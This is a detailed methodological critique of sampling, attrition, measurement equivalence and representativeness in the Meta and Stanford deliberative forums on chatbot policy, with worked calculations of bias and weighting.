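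AI produces live transcripts, estimates whether remarks are toxic and tracks which arguments have come up. If speech recognition works less well in Hindi than in English, for example, the software may prompt a Hindi-speaking group to discuss an argument the group has already covered. A toxicity warning goes to a human supervisor, who needs to understand the remark before deciding whether to intervene.

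Much less is documented about how people did the translation. The Behavioral Insights Team, a behavioural science consultancy that helped design the 2023 forum, reports that it created the educational materials but does not explain who translated them. The methods section of Chang and colleagues' report does not mention translation. Stanford and its partners may have followed the usual good practice for international surveys, in which two translators work independently, reconcile their versions with a reviewer and test the result on a few respondents.

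The 2023 proposals were not easy to translate. One was that chatbots for amusement should prefer "unpredictable and edgy" responses. *Edgy* has no exact equivalent in German, Spanish or Portuguese, so a translator would have to choose something closer to "daring", "provocative" or "offensive". Support would probably be higher for "daring" chatbots than for "offensive" ones, even among people with the same opinions.

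What participants learned from the expert sessions could also vary by country. They heard either different experts in each country, who spoke the local language, or answers relayed by interpreters. This is another reason to treat each national forum as its own event.

### Comparing ratings between countries

Even with perfect translations, a 7 in Brazil may not mean the same as a 7 in Germany. Survey researchers say that a question has *measurement equivalence* if people with the same opinion give the same answer on average, whatever their country or language. A simple model shows what this requires:

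rating = a + b × support + random error

Here *support* is what the researcher wants to measure. The constant a is higher where people tend to choose higher numbers, and b is higher where they spread their answers more widely. It is safe to compare two countries' average opinions directly only if a and b are the same in both.

One reason they may differ is *response style*, a habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence), some prefer the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. These habits vary between countries and with the language of the questionnaire. *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (2006), Anne-Wil Harzing's study of students in 26 countries, found that questionnaires in English produced more middle answers and questionnaires in people's native language more extreme ones. This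 is a particular concern for the 2024 forum, in which many Nigerians and South Africans presumably answered in a second language while most Turks answered in their first.

The 2023 ratings show signs of a Brazilian response style. Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control group on 36 items, 34 of which are proposals rated on the ordinary scale of support. The other two are left out here because one asks people to choose between two positions and the other has averages of 2.2 to 2.5, which suggest that it used a different scale. The averages below are the participants' ratings before the discussions.

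| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present international organisations' perspectives, even where they conflict with local ones | 7.49 | 7.06 | 5.97 | 6.30 |
| Present national organisations' perspectives, whatever their human rights records | 6.17 | 4.21 | 4.61 | 5.10 |
| *Difference* | 1.32 | 2.85 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 7.35 | 6.83 | 7.14 | 6.92 |
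| Be able to give answers that some find offensive, if users are informed | 6.13 | 4.86 | 5.41 | 5.31 |
| *Difference* | 1.22 | 1.97 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| *Average of all 34 proposals* | 6.48 | 5.79 | 5.83 | 5.89 |

Brazilians gave the highest rating of any country to 24 of the 34 proposals, including several that conflict. They were the most favourable both to inoffensive chatbots and to chatbots that may offend. Real enthusiasm for AI could be part of the explanation, since 77.6% of them thought AI had a positive impact, well above the share in any other country. But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a proposal regardless of its content, more easily explains support for both sides of a question.

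Acquiescence does not fully explain the ratings, since Brazilians gave the lowest ratings to two proposals that would stop chatbots from answering questions outside their purpose, which fits a real preference for fewer restrictions. The report offers no way to separate response style from opinion. Researchers usually test for equivalence by asking several questions about the same attitude and checking whether the answers are related in the same way in each country. The forum's proposals were not written for such a test.

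Comparisons within a country are safer, because subtracting one rating from another removes the constant a. When national perspectives are compared with international ones in this way, Brazilians were almost exactly like Spaniards and Americans, and Germans stood out. The ratings for national perspectives alone were 6.17 in Brazil and 4.21 in Germany. The Behavioral Insights Team called Brazil an outlier for its emphasis on local perspectives. The ratings give that conclusion little support, though the team analysed a sample of the discussions and may have picked up something that the ratings do not capture.

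The same subtraction makes changes of opinion easier to compare than opinions themselves. If Brazilians add half a point to every answer before and after the discussions, the half point cancels out of the change. But differences in b remain, so people who use the whole scale will show larger changes than people who stay near the middle, even if both have changed their minds equally.

The scale also had a "no opinion" option, and an average includes only people who gave a number. If uncertain people choose that option in one country and the midpoint in another, the two averages cover different kinds of people.

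### The German school certificates

Background questions also need to be equivalent across countries. Chang and colleagues sorted education in all four countries into four levels, from primary education or less to at least some university. The German data record only school certificates, so the summary puts 100% of German participants at the secondary level, and a reader could conclude that none of them had been to university.

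German surveys normally ask separately about school certificates and about any later apprenticeship or degree. Without the second answer, nobody can combine the German figures properly with those for the other countries.

The report also appears to swap two of the certificates. It equates the Realschule with about nine years of school and the Hauptschule with about ten, but the Hauptschule certificate usually follows year 9 and the Realschule certificate year 10. The results are unaffected if the mistake is only in the explanation, but if someone also swapped the labels in the data, the opinions reported for each group belong to the other.

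Swapping the Hauptschule and Realschule certificates in the data would affect the national averages much less. The published shares correspond to 25 people with the Hauptschule certificate, 109 with the Realschule certificate and 254 with the Abitur. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the shares among people aged 15 and over in 2019 at roughly 29%, 30% and 34%, counting equivalent certificates. Because the Hauptschule and Realschule shares of the population are almost equal, weighting to these figures would give the smallest group a weight of more than four whichever of the two certificates its members held.

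If YouGov weighted the German sample fully to the national education shares, the design effect would be about 2.1 by Kish's formula, and the sample would be only as informative as fewer than 200 equally weighted people. On the same basis, weighting reduced Brazil's effective sample size by about a fifth.

Chang and colleagues find that Germans with different school-leaving certificates generally agreed, with no gap above 20 percentage points before the discussions. This is weak evidence that education made little difference in Germany, because the Abitur group includes people with very different later education, and the smallest group has only 25 people, so its level of support has a standard error of about 10 points.

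## Who dropped out between the first survey and the last

People who were offline or did not speak a forum's language could not be sampled. Others took the baseline survey but did not go on to the forum. YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults for the 2023 forum, and fewer than one in ten of them (1,545) became participants.

### The 2023 losses by country

Chang and colleagues report how many people remained at each stage. A person counts as a participant only after attending the forum and answering the second survey, so "turnout" in the table means the share of invited people who did both.

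| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| *Share interested* | 38.3% | 30.3% | 32.4% | 33.2% | 33.5% |
| Invited | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Participants | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| *Turnout* | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
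| Assigned to control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Finished control group | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| *Control completion* | 76.7% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

The question about interest removed two-thirds of the sample, and three in five of the people the organisers then invited did not take part. Brazil had the most interest and the lowest turnout. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of people surveyed who would have taken part if the organisers had invited everyone who was interested: about 12% in Brazil and Germany, 13% in the United States and 14% in Spain. Saying yes in a survey takes no effort, and Brazilians' apparent tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated their stated interest. Weekend work or bad connections may also have kept some of them away, but nobody has published the reasons people gave.

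The organisers seem to have expected a much lower turnout, of about 20%, since they invited about 1,000 people per country to fill 200 places. Chang and colleagues call the actual response "overwhelming". It made the national samples larger and so reduced random error, but most of those invited still did not attend.

Some of the published counts disagree, though not in ways that change the overall pattern of dropout. Chang and colleagues give the number of interviews in Spain as 3,897 in their text and 3,987 in their table. The table must be right, because only 3,987 fits the total of 16,344. The text also lists 399 German and 413 Spanish participants, while the table lists 402 and 414, which is why overall turnout appears as both 38.8% and 38.9%. The American control group has 238 members in the table and 244 in the later comparisons of opinion. Using 244 would raise its completion rate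 from 61.2% to 62.7%.

### Four kinds of loss

People dropped out of the 2023 forum at four stages. Some said they were not interested. Some were interested and received an invitation but never came. Others came but left before the end, and others stayed to the end but did not answer the second survey.

Of the four losses, only the one from lack of interest can be calculated exactly from the published counts, at 10,868 people. The other three total 2,429 people, and Chang and colleagues don't separate them. They also don't define attendance, so it's unclear whether someone who logged in on Saturday and skipped Sunday received the second survey.

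If none of the 166 discussion groups had more than twelve members, at most 166 × 12 = 1,992 people attended. Since 1,545 attended and finished, no more than about 450 could have left early or ignored the second survey, and at least 1,980 of the 2,429 never came. This assumes that the groups kept the same members all weekend. If many people came to only one session, more people could have attended.

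Each stage probably loses different kinds of people. To be considered for the forum, respondents had to express interest and agree to let YouGov share their email addresses with Stanford's lab, which would use them to register participants on the discussion platform. People who guard their personal data closely are more likely to refuse, and several of the forum's proposals concerned whether chatbots should use people's past conversations and online activity. The recruitment process may therefore have removed some of the strongest opponents of those proposals before the discussions began, and weighting by age, gender and education would not correct for their absence.

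Not turning up may have more to do with circumstances. A nurse who was interested in September may find in October that she has to work the weekend of the forum. If her shifts are unrelated to her views on chatbots, her absence makes the sample smaller without biasing it.

The event itself may have driven away people who left partway through, so their absence has the most direct effect on participants' ratings of the forum. In its reports on the 2025 wearables forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that 87% of American participants and 93.3% of Indian participants found the event valuable. Both figures exclude anyone who left out of boredom or annoyance and did not answer the second survey. If one in ten American attendees was missing for this reason, and only half of them had found the event valuable, the figure for all American attendees would be about 83%.

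### How much bias the missing people could cause

Losing people makes a result wrong on average only if the people who remain have different opinions from those who leave. Statisticians call this error *non-response bias*:

non-response bias = share missing × (average of people present − average of people missing)

This formula has the same form as the one for coverage error, but here the missing people could have entered the sample but did not stay in it.

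In the United States, 393 of the 4,082 people interviewed became participants, so 90.4% were missing. Suppose 60% of the participants supported a proposal before the discussions, against 50% of everyone else. Support among all 4,082 would then be about 51%, and the participants' figure would be too high by

0.904 × (60 − 50) ≈ 9 points

if weighting removed none of the difference. With so many people missing, nearly the whole gap turns into bias. If six of the ten points remained after weighting for age, gender, race and education, the bias would be about 5.4 points. By comparison, the standard error for a proposal with 50% support in a sample of 393 is 2.5 points.

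The 90.4% slightly overstates the loss because it includes the 389 Americans whom the organisers put in the control group, some of whom would have come if invited. If we count only people who were uninterested or would have stayed away, the loss is about 86.5%, and a 10-point gap would produce a bias of 8.7 points.

Dividing the bias by stage shows where it could arise. If the control group started out like the people who received invitations, the American figure is

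0.668 × (interested − uninterested) + 0.594 × (participants − absentees)

where the words stand for each group's average opinion, 0.668 is the share of respondents who were not interested, and 0.594 is the share of invited people who did not become participants. Suppose interested people were six points more favourable to a proposal than uninterested people, and participants three points more favourable than absentees. The stages would then contribute 4.0 and 1.8 points, for a total bias of 5.8.

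Chang and colleagues could estimate both gaps without contacting anyone again if the baseline survey included questions about the proposals for all respondents. They call it the "initial pre-survey", which suggests that it did. But they compare the participants only with the control group, whose members had also expressed interest. This leaves out the larger loss, the 10,868 people who had not expressed interest.

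A low participation rate does not by itself prove a large bias. In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva reviewed 59 studies of non-response and found that the response rate was a poor guide to the size of the bias, which varied a good deal between questions in the same survey. This supports Stanford's practice of checking whether the sample resembles the population instead of judging it by turnout, but a good match on one question does not guarantee a good match on another. In the 2023 forum, the results most at risk are those on privacy and on whether people should use chatbots freely, since attitudes to both could affect whether someone joins an online event about AI.

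All of these calculations start with the 16,344 people who answered the baseline survey. Chang and colleagues do not report how many panel members YouGov asked to take it, so outside readers cannot calculate its response rate.

### Who went into the control group

The control group's members, like everyone who was invited, had expressed interest. This is a strength of the design, because if Stanford had compared participants with the general public, any difference in how their opinions changed could have come from comparing people who like such events with people who don't.

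Researchers usually make groups equivalent by assigning people at random, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. Interest alone doesn't make them equivalent. If the organisers had invited the first thousand people to reply and put later ones in the control group, the people they invited might have been keener from the beginning.

Chang and colleagues use the terms "treatment" and "control" but do not say whether the assignment was random. These terms are standard in randomised experiments, but researchers also use them for groups formed in other ways. Estelle Ciesla, who contributed to Chang and colleagues' report, explains in the abstract of a conference paper on the forum, *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling*, that the control group was meant to show that changes of opinion were "a direct result" of the event. The abstract does not describe how the organisers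 chose the group's members. CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, claims more strongly on its *Science and Technology* page that the small groups and separate control groups "ensured" that the results reflected the effects of deliberation. That page does not establish that the assignment was random either.

Of those interested, the organisers invited 69% of Brazilians, 71% of Americans, 73% of Spaniards and 78% of Germans. These proportions don't show whether the organisers assigned invitations at random either, because random assignment can produce any of them if they choose the number of invitations for each country in advance.

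A direct check of the random assignment would compare the baseline answers of all 3,974 people who received invitations with those of all 1,502 people assigned to the control group. If the assignment was random, the differences should be small. The published comparisons cover the 1,545 invited people and 1,108 control group members who finished, so a difference between them, such as the one in German opinions before the event, could come from the assignment or from people dropping out later.

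### Differential attrition

Even perfectly random assignment would not have kept the groups comparable, because of *differential attrition*, in which people drop out of two groups at different rates or for different reasons. The control group had to answer one more survey, and 74% of its members did. The people invited to the forum also had to give up about six hours of a weekend, and 39% of them became participants. The forum participants were therefore much more heavily selected than the control members who answered the last survey, although everyone in both groups had initially expressed interest.

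The gap between the two groups' dropout rates was 45 percentage points in Brazil, 41 in Germany, 34 in Spain and 21 in the United States. The American gap is the smallest mainly because the control group there lost so many people. The American groups are not necessarily more alike, since people who ignore a second survey may be quite different from people who skip a weekend event.

Chang and colleagues measure the forum's effect by subtracting the control group's change in opinion from the participants' change, a calculation called *difference-in-differences*. If participants start half a point more favourable to a proposal and would have stayed half a point ahead without the forum, the subtraction removes that gap. The method does not work if the two groups would have changed by different amounts without the forum.

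An invented example with the actual rates shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose the organisers randomly assign 100 interested people to each group. In each group, 39 people follow the news about AI, and their rating of a proposal would rise by one point between the surveys with or without the forum. The other 61 people's ratings would not change. Only the 39 news followers attend the forum, and the discussions have no effect on anyone.

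| | People who finish | News followers among them | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 | 39 | +1.00 |
| Control group | 74 | 39 | +0.53 |
| *Difference* | | | *+0.47* |

In this example, the forum appears to have raised the rating by almost half a point on the 0–10 scale, although it had no effect. The example is extreme, because attendance never depends so completely on one characteristic. But opinions did change without deliberation. On several proposals, the control group's average moved by about half a point between the surveys in at least one country. Nobody knows whether the people who attended would have moved by the same amount without deliberating.

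Difference-in-differences has a further problem when the event causes people to leave. Kim, Dale and Tsoir use the method on the 2023 data in *Rebuilding Trust?* to study how the forum affected trust in other people and in the sponsoring company. Suppose the event raised trust in the company by one point for 50 people and lowered it by one point for another 50. The average effect is zero. If ten of the people who lost trust then skipped the second survey, the remaining 90 would show an average gain of 0.11 points. The control group cannot correct for this because its members did not attend the event. Whether this happened in 2023 depends on how many people left early and why, which Chang and colleagues do not report separately.

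Weighting could correct for differences such as older people attending more often than younger ones, but not for differences in interest in AI news or trust in Meta, because YouGov had no population targets for those.

### Payment and practical help

The organisers could reduce dropout by making it easier to attend. Meta offers technology, internet connections and childcare, but does not report how many people received them. If only a handful did, the offer can't have changed the sample much.

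Payment may attract people who aren't especially interested in AI. The methods section of Chang and colleagues' report on the 2023 forum does not give the amount or timing of payment. If the organisers paid only after the second survey, few of those who attended would have skipped it, and nearly all of the 2,429 missing people would have either not attended or left early. Paying everyone the same amount could also raise turnout among students while making little difference to well-paid professionals.

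### The 2024 and 2025 forums

For the later forums, the public accounts give the number of people at the end but not the number at the beginning.

| Forum | Participants | Finished control group | Invited | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 forum | 1,545 | 1,108 | 3,974 | 38.9% |
| 2024 forum | 887 | 1,033 | Not given | Unknown |
| Industry-wide forum | 503 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
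| Wearables forum, United States | 319 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Wearables forum, India | 261 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

In 2023 the control group was smaller than the group of participants, but in 2024 it was larger, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's figures. This could be because turnout was lower in the five countries of the 2024 forum or because the organisers assigned more people to the control group, and the final counts fit either explanation.

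The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta don't mention a control group in their public summaries of the industry-wide forum, but the wearables forum had one in each country. On a four-level education scale, the control group in the United States averaged 2.94 and the participants 2.93. In India, the control group averaged 2.51 and the participants 2.84, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.004). Differential attrition could explain the gap if Indians with more schooling were more likely to accept an invitation and stay to the end. But the two groups may also have differed from the start, and nobody outside the lab can tell which happened without knowing how many people were invited and their education levels.

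### What a follow-up of the absentees would show

After the 2023 forum, the organisers did not send the second survey to people who had accepted the idea of a forum and received an invitation but did not attend. They could easily have done so, since these people had already agreed to share their email addresses.

A follow-up would help most with differential attrition. If assignment was random and everyone answered, researchers could make an *intention-to-treat* comparison, which compares everyone invited, whether or not they attended, with the whole control group. In the invented example, 39 of the 100 people invited change by one point and 61 do not change, so the average change is 0.39. The whole control group also changes by an average of 0.39, so the comparison correctly gives a difference of zero.

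When the difference is not zero, the researcher can convert it into an effect on those who attended:

effect on attenders = (average change of all invited − average change of all controls) / share who attended

If the discussions had raised the news followers' ratings by half a point more, the average change among everyone invited would be 0.39 × 1.5 = 0.585, and the formula would give (0.585 − 0.39) / 0.39 = 0.5, which is again correct. However, the estimate is less precise, because dividing by 0.39 makes the random error in the difference about 2.6 times as large.

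The conversion also assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who stay away, which is doubtful here. Chang and colleagues write that a significant number of participants tried chatbots after being invited, and the share who had used one rose by 7 to 12 points, depending on the country. Some absentees may have done the same out of curiosity, or read the information pack before deciding not to come. The follow-up would have to include questions about both.

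Many absentees would ignore another survey, so the organisers could instead choose a few hundred of them at random, telephone them, offer a fee and keep trying until most had answered. Each reply would represent several absentees in the analysis. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this approach in 1946 for people who did not return postal questionnaires. The organisers could also use the calls to find out why people stayed away. A second date would help more than a larger fee if most absentees had been working, but neither would solve the problem if they had distrusted Meta.

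A survey can't show what the absentees would have thought after deliberating. To learn that, the organisers would need to persuade some of them to attend. They could offer a much higher payment to a randomly chosen half of the people invited to the next forum, then compare the two halves. If the higher payment raised turnout from 40% to 60% and final opinions barely differed between the halves, the lower turnout of the earlier forums would be less worrying. If opinions differed noticeably, the reluctant people who came for the extra money must have reached different conclusions from the willing ones.

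## Tests of whether the samples were representative

Because so many people dropped out, Stanford had to show that those who remained still resembled the public. Chang and colleagues report as their first key finding that the 2023 participants were "highly representative" of the four countries' populations, and that the results therefore apply to the general public in each. To check this, they compared the participants' demographics and opinions with those of the control group.

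A sample is *demographically representative* if its mix of ages, sexes, levels of schooling and so on matches the population's, and *attitudinally representative* if its opinions match too. Demographics are fairly easy to test, because almost every country has a census or a large government survey to compare with. No census covers opinions about chatbots, so to test attitudes researchers need a probability survey that asked the same question at about the same time, or at least the answers of everybody the organisers approached at the start.

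Organisers concentrate on demographics partly because volunteers for deliberation are likely to be older and better educated than the public, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes. But people who judge an assembly from outside seem to care more about opinions. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports two British surveys, of 1,151 and 576 people, in which respondents repeatedly chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Each profile gave seven characteristics, such as gender, age, education and region, along with the person's party, concern about climate change, or both. Demographics had some effect on the choices, but party and views on climate had much more, which suggests that a Conservative pensioner would usually prefer a young Conservative to a pensioner who votes Labour.

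### Demographics

Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on gender, age and education. The table gives the share of women and, for age and education, the category with the largest gap. The control group's figure comes first in each cell.

| | Women | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 49.0% / 49.5% | 45–54: 16.3% / 12.0% | Secondary: 54.0% / 42.2% |
| Germany | 50.9% / 51.8% | 25–34: 19.2% / 13.3% | No usable data |
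| Spain | 49.0% / 48.7% | 35–44: 17.1% / 19.6% | Secondary: 32.5% / 27.1% |
| United States | 50.3% / 50.4% | Over 54: 39.3% / 37.3% | Secondary: 36.8% / 33.6% |

The Spanish education table lists the share of participants with some university education as "5880.0%", a misprint. Subtracting the other three categories from 100% gives 49.2%, close to the control group's 46.4%.

Brazil is the only country where the participants and the control group differed greatly in schooling. Besides the gap in secondary education, 21.7% of the participants had primary education or less, against 13.2% of the control group. This probably had little effect on the comparison of opinions. Support for one proposal, that a chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role, was 12 to 25 percentage points higher among the least-schooled Brazilians than in the other education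 groups. Because their share was only 8.5 points larger among the participants than in the control group, the difference would raise total support by only one or two points.

Agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that the samples were representative, because YouGov weighted both groups on age, gender and education. If the percentages are weighted, as the Brazilian figures suggest, a close match mainly reflects the weighting. Both groups can also differ from the population in the same way, and Chang and colleagues do not report census figures for comparison.

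People aged 55 and over were underrepresented in Brazil and Spain and overrepresented in Germany. In Brazil, they make up about 28% of adults according to the 2022 census, but they were 19.2% of the participants and 15.7% of the control group. In Spain, they are roughly 40% of adults, but were 31.7% of the participants and 32.5% of the control group. In Germany, they are about 45% of adults, but were 51.3% of the participants and 48.7% of the control group. Both groups were close to the population figure only in the United States, where it is about 39%.

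In three countries, the participants and the control group resembled each other more than either resembled the adult population. YouGov could have corrected this by weighting to the full population, so its unidentified weighting targets outside the United States may have described a narrower group, such as internet users or voters.

### Opinions before the discussions

To check attitudes, Chang and colleagues compared the two groups' average pre-event ratings of 36 proposals on the 0-to-10 scale. They called a gap statistically significant if one that large would occur less than 5% of the time between groups with the same true average. With 36 proposals, about 1.8 gaps per country (36 × 0.05) should be significant by chance alone.

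| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant gaps | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest gap | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Average gap, all 36 proposals | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

(The averages are calculated from the published ratings and ignore the direction of each gap.)

The results for Brazil, Spain and the United States look much as they would if the groups had held the same opinions. If the 36 tests were independent, three or more significant gaps would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The average gaps are also modest. Chang and colleagues don't publish standard deviations, but if the standard deviation of individual ratings were about 2.8 points, chance alone would produce an average gap of a little under 0.2 points.

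Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between the German participants and the control group. Three of the 13 gaps were significant at the 0.1% level, and the probability of finding even one such gap by chance among 36 proposals is below 4%. The differences also form a pattern, with the German participants more cautious than the control group on most of the proposals.

| Proposal | Control group | Participants | Gap |
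|---|---|---|---|
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 4.83 | 3.77 | −1.06 |
| Use extra data, such as online activity, to personalise answers | 4.98 | 4.04 | −0.94 |
| Present local organisations' perspectives, whatever their human rights records | 4.55 | 3.68 | −0.87 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user isn't informed | 3.53 | 2.76 | −0.77 |
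| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 7.59 | 8.23 | +0.64 |
| Rely mainly on recognised authorities such as the World Health Organization | 7.14 | 7.71 | +0.57 |

Chang and colleagues reply that the gaps are small and that both groups were on the same side of the midpoint on all 13 proposals. That is good evidence of whether Germans approve or disapprove, but it is less convincing on how strongly they feel. The 13 German gaps averaged 0.67 points, slightly more than the 0.62-point average of the eight significant effects that Chang and colleagues attribute to deliberation in Germany. The differences between the groups are therefore too large to dismiss if effects of that size count as findings about deliberation.

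The cause of the German gaps depends partly on how the organisers formed the groups, which Chang and colleagues don't explain. *Beyond Polarization*, which uses the 2023 data, says that assignment to treatment or control "is at random". This is the clearest statement available, but it comes from a general description of events on Stanford's platform, not a record of what happened in 2023. If assignment was random in 2023, the gaps arose mainly from later dropout, which removed 60% of invited Germans but only 19% of the control group. Among interested Germans, then, those who spent a weekend on the forum were more wary of chatbots than those who only filled in a second survey, and weighting by age, gender and education did not remove the difference.

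The American result also calls for some caution, because the only significant gap there was 0.39 points, while five gaps of more than half a point were not significant. In Germany, where the groups were about the same size, a gap of 0.35 was significant at the 1% level. Both results can be right only if the Americans' ratings on the proposals concerned were more than twice as spread out as the Germans'. That is possible, but the significance marks could also be wrong, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the standard deviations.

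Even a correct test can miss real differences in groups of this size. With a standard deviation of 2.8, the American comparison would miss a true gap of half a point about four times in ten. "No significant difference" therefore means the groups were not far apart, but the test could easily miss a gap of a few tenths of a point.

### The people who were not interested

The attitude check could miss a large error because everyone in both the participant and control groups had expressed interest in the forum. If interested people rated humanlike chatbots a point higher than everyone else did, both groups would share that difference, and comparing them would not reveal it.

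YouGov probably has the data to compare people who expressed interest with those who did not. Chang and colleagues write that the control group completed only two surveys. These were the baseline survey, through which YouGov found them, and one after the event, so they must have first rated the proposals in the baseline survey. Unless YouGov asked only people who had already expressed interest to rate the proposals, it also has ratings from the 10,868 who had not. Neither the forum report nor the abstract of Ciesla's conference paper on participation compares the two groups.

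The analysis would be simple and quite precise. In the United States, it would compare 1,357 interested people with 2,725 uninterested ones, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.09 points if ratings had the same spread as before. Researchers could then compare the participants with all 4,082 respondents to see how much of the gap the weights removed. If almost no gap remained, Stanford would have much better evidence for its claim than it has published.

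*Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) reports a similar comparison for an online deliberation on population policy in Singapore. The 2,006 people who took the first survey broadly matched the population on gender, ethnicity, housing, age, education and income, but the 510 who went on to deliberate matched it less well.

*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) compares volunteers for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly, with respondents to the European Social Survey, a large academic survey. The researchers treated the survey's respondents as a random sample of the population and used the differences between the two groups to estimate how likely various kinds of people were to volunteer. The assembly's organisers had sent out 30,000 letters of invitation. They also selected members by how worried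 they were about climate change, using an opinion poll as the target, so that enthusiasts could not fill the seats.

An equivalent for Meta's forums would be a probability survey that included a few of the forums' questions. Organisers could then compare the sample's opinions with the survey's results and, if necessary, weight the sample to match. Nobody seems to have run such a survey, but one background question in the 2023 forum is similar to one that an American probability panel answered that year.

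### Chatbot use in the United States

Before the discussions, 59.5% of the American participants said they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked its probability panel about ChatGPT since early 2023.

Pew Research Center (2023) found that 14% of adults had used ChatGPT for work, learning or entertainment as of March 2023. Pew Research Center (2024) asked whether people had ever used it, and 18% said they had in July 2023 and 23% in February 2024. The share was therefore probably about 20% when the forum took place, and it was three times as high among forum participants.

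Random error is far too small to explain this gap. The participants' figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and about 5,000 people answered Pew's question in February 2024. The difference in wording could matter more. The forum's question included "similar chatbots", so people who had used only Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot would count as users in the forum but not in Pew's survey. But this would explain the whole gap only if nearly 40% of American adults had used another chatbot without ever trying ChatGPT, which was by far the best known.

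A looser reading of the question could explain more. Some participants may have thought of the chat windows on bank and airline websites, which many Americans had used by 2023. The published report doesn't give the full question, so it's hard to judge how likely this was.

The timing of the question explains less. Some participants tried a chatbot after being invited, but this could not have affected their answers if the question was in the baseline survey, which came before the invitations. Even if they answered later, the effect was probably limited. The share of chatbot users among American participants rose by 11.8 points between the first and last surveys, a period that included the briefing materials and a weekend of discussions about chatbots. Subtracting the same amount from the first figure would still leave it near 48%.

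The sample's age and education don't explain its high share of chatbot users either. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, which reports a survey from early 2025, also shows that 33% of adults under 30, the heaviest users, had tried ChatGPT in 2023 and 43% in 2024. Even a forum made up entirely of people in their twenties would be expected to contain fewer users than this one, whose members had an average age of 47. Among people with postgraduate degrees, the share was only 52% even in 2025. Unless the question's wording accounts for most of the gap, the participants had much more experience of chatbots than other Americans of their age and education.

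The excess of chatbot users could come from YouGov's panel, whose members chose to answer surveys online, or from the forum, which appealed to people curious about AI. The baseline survey could help distinguish these explanations. If about 60% of all 4,082 American respondents had used a chatbot, the excess would come from the panel or the wording of the question, but if only 30% had, most of it would come from differences in who volunteered and who turned up.

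### Users and non-users

Having too many users in the sample skews the results only on the minority of questions where users and non-users disagreed. Chang and colleagues report that non-users were generally more cautious on these questions. They found few significant differences between the two groups in Brazil and Germany. In Spain, users were about 15 percentage points more favourable to humanlike chatbots, the widest gap in that country before the discussions.

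The United States had some of the largest gaps. American users were 20 to 30 points more favourable to people using chatbots for help with their relationships with other people, and the gaps on humanlike chatbots and unrestricted use were of similar size. American users were also slightly more supportive of chatbots that may offend and of chatbots drawing on past conversations.

The error in the national result is the excess share of users in the sample multiplied by the difference in support between users and non-users. The true share of users under the forum's broader wording is unknown, so the table shows the error for three assumed values.

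| True share of users in the US | Excess in the sample | Error if users are 20 points more favourable | Error if users are 30 points more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (close to Pew's figures) | 39.5 points | 7.9 points | 11.9 points |
| 30% | 29.5 points | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |
| 40% | 19.5 points | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |

The most generous of these assumptions doubles Pew's figure to allow for other chatbots, and it still gives errors of about 4 to 6 points on the proposals where Americans were most divided. Using Pew's figure unadjusted gives errors of 8 to 12 points, which could make minority support look like a majority. On a proposal where users and non-users were only five points apart, the error would be at most 2 points.

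American users and non-users moved slightly closer together during the discussions, so having too many of one group in the sample would distort the final ratings a little less than the first ones. Brazil had an exception, in which non-users became less willing to let chatbots give offensive answers to informed users, and the difference between the two groups grew from slight to significant.

Researchers could correct the totals by weighting on chatbot use. Reducing users from 59.5% to 20% of the American sample would require a weight of about 0.34 for each user and 1.98 for each non-user. The design effect would be about 1.65 by Kish's formula, so the 393 participants would give the precision of roughly 239. That loss of precision would be worth accepting for proposals with an error of 8 points or more. The correction would work fully only if the non-users who attended the forum thought like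 those who stayed away, and people who spent a weekend discussing chatbots without ever having tried one may have been unusual.

Weighting also can't change who took part in the discussions. An average group of ten in the United States included six people who had used a chatbot. With Pew's proportions it would have included two, and the other eight would have been discussing something they had never used. It is hard to guess whether that would have made them more cautious or more open to persuasion.

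Pew's figures cover only the United States. The share of participants who were users was slightly higher in the other countries, from 61.7% in Germany to 64.2% in Spain, so the same check would be worth making there. In Spain, every ten percentage points by which the sample overrepresented users would raise measured support for humanlike chatbots by about 1.5 points.

### The 2024 forum and outside researchers

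The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says the 2024 forum's sample was representative by gender, but a caption on the same page more broadly describes the participants as representative of the general population. The lab also says the participants and control group were balanced on demographics and attitudes toward AI.

Balance between the two groups helps measure change, but as a test of representativeness it has the same limit as in 2023. The summary includes no figures for the balance and doesn't specify whether "attitudes toward AI" included ratings of the forum's 19 proposals or only general questions, such as whether AI has a positive impact.

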